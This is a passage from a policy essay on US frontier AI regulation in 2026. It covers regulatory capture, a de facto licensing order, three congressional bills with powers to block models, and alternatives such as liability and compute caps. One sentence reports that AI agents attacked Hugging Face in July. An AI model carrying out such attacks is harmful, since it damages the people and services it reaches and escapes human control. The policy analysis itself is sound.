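Safety assurances are among the examples of agenda-setting. Some interviewees worried that Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy and the White House commitments would become the starting point for regulation. An official without a plan might begin with a document a company has already written, and such documents set out how to continue development. A former congressional staffer said companies also like to fight in the "technical weeds", where they know more than anyone else. This forces people to argue about test scores when they want to question whether development should continue at all.

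But companies also set the agenda with arguments that have little to do with safety, telling policymakers that regulation would help China win or that developers were too important to the economy to restrain. Most interviewees feared that regulatory capture would lead to weak regulation or none. Only three discussed companies using AI policy to affect competition, which is some evidence against the claim that safety warnings are mainly a way to shut out rivals. *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025), which opposes a central AI regulator, also notes that technology companies have rarely lobbied for rules to keep competitors out.

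Wei and colleagues propose building technical expertise in government and civil society, so officials depend less on companies for information. They also want independent funding for research, stricter ethics rules for officials who move to industry, more disclosure of lobbying, and procedural safeguards such as independent reviews. Most of the experts they interviewed doubted that disclosure alone would do much. One interviewee stressed the period before anyone has drafted a bill, when the framing is still open and the most powerful companies are already involved. Giving other groups access at that stage would address agenda-setting most directly.

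The interviews show which channels knowledgeable outsiders considered important, but not how much any channel changed a law. The list shown to interviewees may have prompted some of their answers. Wei and colleagues warn against concluding that companies had already captured American AI policy, and most interviewees did not believe they had.

*Big AI's Regulatory Capture* (Birhane, Angius and colleagues, 2026) identifies 249 instances of capture in news articles about major AI events. The most common accompanying arguments were that regulation stifles innovation, that it is red tape, and that AI serves the national interest. Safety is not among them, which counts against the idea that safety framing is the industry's main way to avoid regulation. But news articles may miss subtler influence, such as an official quietly copying an industry safety framework.

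*Law Proofing the Future* (2026) suggests how concern for safety could still help the industry. Legislators in a hurry to protect the public know little about the technology, so they turn for advice to the dominant companies, which have their own interests. In *Anti-Regulatory AI* (2025), Rui-Jie Yew and Brian Judge argue that companies can use safety practices to steer regulators towards voluntary standards.

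There is little causal evidence for any of this. None of these studies, nor Leach's study of Senate hearings, traces a clause in an enacted law to how companies talked about safety. Researchers could look for such a link by comparing successive drafts of a law with what companies told its drafters, then asking the drafters why they removed a ban or a power to halt. They would also need to separate the effect of safety talk from that of ordinary lobbying. For example, Wei and colleagues' interviewees mentioned attempts to weaken the EU's AI Act by widening its exemption for open-source models, which a company can pursue without mentioning safety.

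### The June order and "de facto licensing"

Donald Trump's administration came to power opposed to AI regulation. On 2 June 2026 Trump signed an executive order that called for a "voluntary framework" under which companies would share frontier models with the government. According to the Center for American Progress's *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, the order stated that it did not authorise any "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement". A Just Security article noted that the administration could not lawfully have created such a requirement without authority from an existing statute or a new law.

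The order formally gave the government no power to refuse a model, but ten days later the Commerce Department imposed export controls that took Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models offline until 1 July. The Brennan Center (2026) calls these controls a "chaotic" ban on foreigners using Fable 5. On 26 June OpenAI limited its new GPT-5.6 to a small group of partners at the government's request. Axios reported on 8 July that the administration had approved a wider launch.

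*The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026), an article in the legal publication Lawfare, calls this a de facto licensing system. Conner also wrote the piece for the Center for American Progress, a liberal think tank, but *What Should Be Done* (2026), from the right-leaning Foundation for American Innovation, also calls the order an involuntary licensing regime in practice. However, *The Trump administration is now dictating access to frontier AI models* (2026) reports that a White House official denied giving approvals for private companies' releases.

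These events count against the view that safety framing prevents governments from refusing a technology. An administration that had promised to leave the industry alone kept a frontier model from the public for 19 days because it feared cyberattacks. It could do this in practice even though its own order disclaimed any licensing. But the refusal was temporary and concerned access to existing models. Export controls govern who may receive a technology, so they are a poor tool for deciding whether a company should train its next model.

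They are also a poor substitute for a law. Saif Khan, who advised the Biden administration on technology, called the system "opaque, almost vibes-based", according to PYMNTS. The administration finished its voluntary framework in August but did not publish it. Conner points out that a president could secretly give one political party early access to a model, or hold back one company's product while approving a competitor's. He would give the president only a temporary power to restrict models, subject to public disclosure, court review and possibly a congressional override.

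A power to stop any AI model for any reason would satisfy people who want governments to be able to refuse AI, but it would also give an official enormous influence over what AI companies may build and what their systems may say.

### The bills before Congress

By early December 2026 Congress had three main frontier AI proposals before it. According to *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026), all three would create a regulator in the Commerce Department to oversee tests of advanced models, and would let the government block dangerous ones. None of the three is law. The table compares them with the draft bill that Anthropic had circulated privately, which Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Pitches Congress a Draft AI Safety Bill, Politico Reports* (2026) summarises.

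| Proposal | Who tests the models | When the government can stop one |
|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act (Lori Trahan) | Independent organisations | When it judges the model dangerous, though the bill sets no binding federal safety standards |
| MONITOR Act (Adam Schiff) | Independent organisations | By withholding approval, which every advanced model needs before release |
| SAFE AI Act (Don Beyer, Sara Jacobs and Celeste Maloy; discussion draft) | Government evaluators inside the companies | When a model seems unacceptably dangerous; it must also meet government standards |
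| Anthropic's draft | Registered evaluators, whom the companies may pay | When a foreseeable, imminent risk could cause over $1 billion in damage, or kill or seriously injure more than 50 people |

All four go beyond duties to test and report by letting the government stop a model. They differ in what happens when the risk is uncertain. Suppose evaluators think a new model might help someone make a biological weapon, but their tests are inconclusive. Under the MONITOR Act, the company could not release it until the government approved. Under the FRONTIER Act, the company could release it unless the government stepped in. Under Anthropic's draft, the government would probably have to allow the release, because an inconclusive test hardly shows an imminent risk.

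Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach*, argues that the draft could make it legally harder to stop a dangerous model. He also worries that passing a weak law while Congress was ready to act would prevent a stronger one later. If that happened, a safety measure would clearly have narrowed a government's choices. Anthropic can reply that a high threshold guards against the arbitrary decisions Conner describes. But courts and disclosure rules could provide that protection without requiring officials to wait until a disaster is imminent.

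Anthropic said that its leaked draft of an AI safety bill reflected proposals it had made openly since June. It called the wording that would override some state laws "not precise enough" and promised to rewrite it, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (October 2026).

The SAFE AI Act comes closest to letting the government refuse development as well as release. Regulators could limit how fast capabilities grow or limit the inputs to development, and could require companies to maintain a set level of human oversight. Hashim and colleagues say this would in effect let the government ban fully automated AI research. The Commerce Secretary would get emergency powers to halt models almost at once, but most of the other measures would take 18 months to start. One of the Act's three sponsors, Maloy, is a Republican, and neither of the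 other two proposals is bipartisan.

None of these proposals rejects frontier AI itself. Bernie Sanders, however, has asked Congress to pause advanced AI and ban superintelligence, according to Newsweek's *AI Regulations Take Center Stage in Congress With New Bipartisan Caucus*. Stanciuc (2026), in *Sen.John Kennedy will introduce an AI kill switch bill on Wednesday*, reported in September that senators did not expect Sanders's ban to move forward, but they also did not expect progress on Kennedy's bill or a safety bill from Josh Hawley.

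Constitutional law may also limit what Congress can do. American courts are suspicious of laws that block publication in advance, which makes it hard to ban sharing research or releasing open-weight models, which anyone can download. Thorlin (2026) argues in *The Supreme Court's Open-Weight AI Regulation Gauntlet* that a series of rulings has left the federal government with only a narrow path to regulating these models. Some legislators may therefore avoid proposing a ban because the Supreme Court might strike it down.

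### Did safety warnings make refusal possible?

Safety framing arguably widened the choices of governments. In June, the original version of the FRONTIER Act would have overridden state AI laws for three years, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). In September, a Senate draft combined a power to block unsafe models with limits on state laws (Stan, 2026, *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*). By December, all three main proposals included a power to block models, and none would override stronger state laws. Hashim and colleagues call this last change "a remarkable shift in what's politically acceptable".

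In *With AI Rapidly Evolving, Congress Cannot Afford to Sit on its Hands*, Schiff (2026) argued for action because experts and industry executives were warning of serious threats, and wrote that "we must heed their call". His MONITOR Act would require government approval for every advanced model. He also contrasted AI with social media, which he thinks Congress failed to regulate. Social media companies rarely told legislators that their products might end civilisation, and Congress mostly left them to regulate themselves. This is only one comparison, but it suggests that without safety warnings Congress might have regulated AI less and given government no power to refuse approval for a model.

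The same post also supports the critics. Schiff was glad that the biggest companies were "clamoring for regulation", and called independent monitors inside AI companies, which Amodei had proposed, one of the most promising suggestions. The SAFE AI Act's limits on the growth of capabilities also resemble the pacing Amodei called for in September. The strongest bill thus goes about as far towards stopping AI as the head of a leading company had publicly asked. This would be expected if companies set the agenda, but also if Amodei and the bill's sponsors were responding to the same dangers.

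Other events could explain the shift. AI agents attacked Hugging Face in July, employees spoke out, and AI became an issue in the midterm elections. In September, Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI, 2026) joined consumer, family and safety groups in a letter to the Senate that cited the incidents and the whistleblowers. The groups asked for binding government standards, mandatory independent audits and protection for state laws.

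The letter did not ask for a pause, even though the Future of Life Institute signed it. The groups described their demands as a minimum, and a broad coalition usually has to leave out what only some of its members want. The omission therefore does not prove that reformers had settled for audits, though Chen might see it that way.

The American record suggests that safety framing affects the kind of refusal governments consider more than whether they consider refusal at all. The three bills would let officials stop a particular model because it might cause a disaster, but not because it concentrates wealth or makes workers easier to watch. Governments that have banned whole uses of AI, such as the American cities that prohibited facial recognition and the European Union, which banned social scoring, mostly cited civil liberties and fundamental rights. These cases are too few to prove a rule,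 but they fit Chen's worry about what "safe AI" leaves out.

### Alternatives to conditional release

Critics propose several other ways to control AI. Each would let a government refuse something different.

**Bans on particular uses** are the main demand of the human rights advocates in Just Security. A ban on facial recognition by police is easier to understand than a risk threshold, and nobody has to prove that each new system is dangerous. The essay cites a March 2024 UN resolution urging states to stop using AI systems that cannot comply with human rights law. But exemptions can weaken such bans, as when a law against surveillance exempts the security services, which are among the main users. Bans also do little about general-purpose models, which have no single use to ban.

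**Liability** makes a developer pay for the harm its system causes. It can deter a risky release without requiring a regulator to understand the model in advance. The SAFE AI Act would hold developers liable for unintended actions their models take against third parties. But no company can pay more than it has. Suppose a company worth $1 trillion would make a $5 billion profit from a release that has a 0.1% chance of causing $10 trillion in damage. The expected damage is $10 billion, so society would be better off without the release unless other people gained at least $5 billion from it. But the company can lose only $1 trillion, so its expected loss is $1 billion and it still has a financial reason to go ahead. Liability therefore works better for fraud and bad medical advice than for catastrophes. It also requires victims to win their claims, and Oldenburg and Papyshev cite evidence that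 few AI incidents lead to compensation.

**Competition law** can affect who controls AI. Authorities could block mergers between AI developers and cloud companies, or stop chip suppliers from favouring their partners. These measures would address the complaint that a handful of companies make decisions for everyone, which safety tests do not address. But they could also make a race harder to slow, because more companies would have to agree to hold back. Competition law may itself forbid such an agreement, which is also a problem for Amodei's pacing plan. A legislature that wanted both less concentration and slower development would have to exempt safety agreements and make sure that companies did not use the exemption to fix prices.

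Limits on capability growth come closest to addressing the decision to build. A regulator could cap the computing power used in each training run and raise the cap only gradually. If the cap doubled every year, a company that wanted to use ten times as much computing power would have to wait a little over three years. Governments can measure computing power more easily than intelligence or danger. But companies keep getting more from the same chips, so a fixed amount of computing power would produce a stronger model each year. Regulators would therefore also need to limit capabilities directly, including those of models that companies use only internally.
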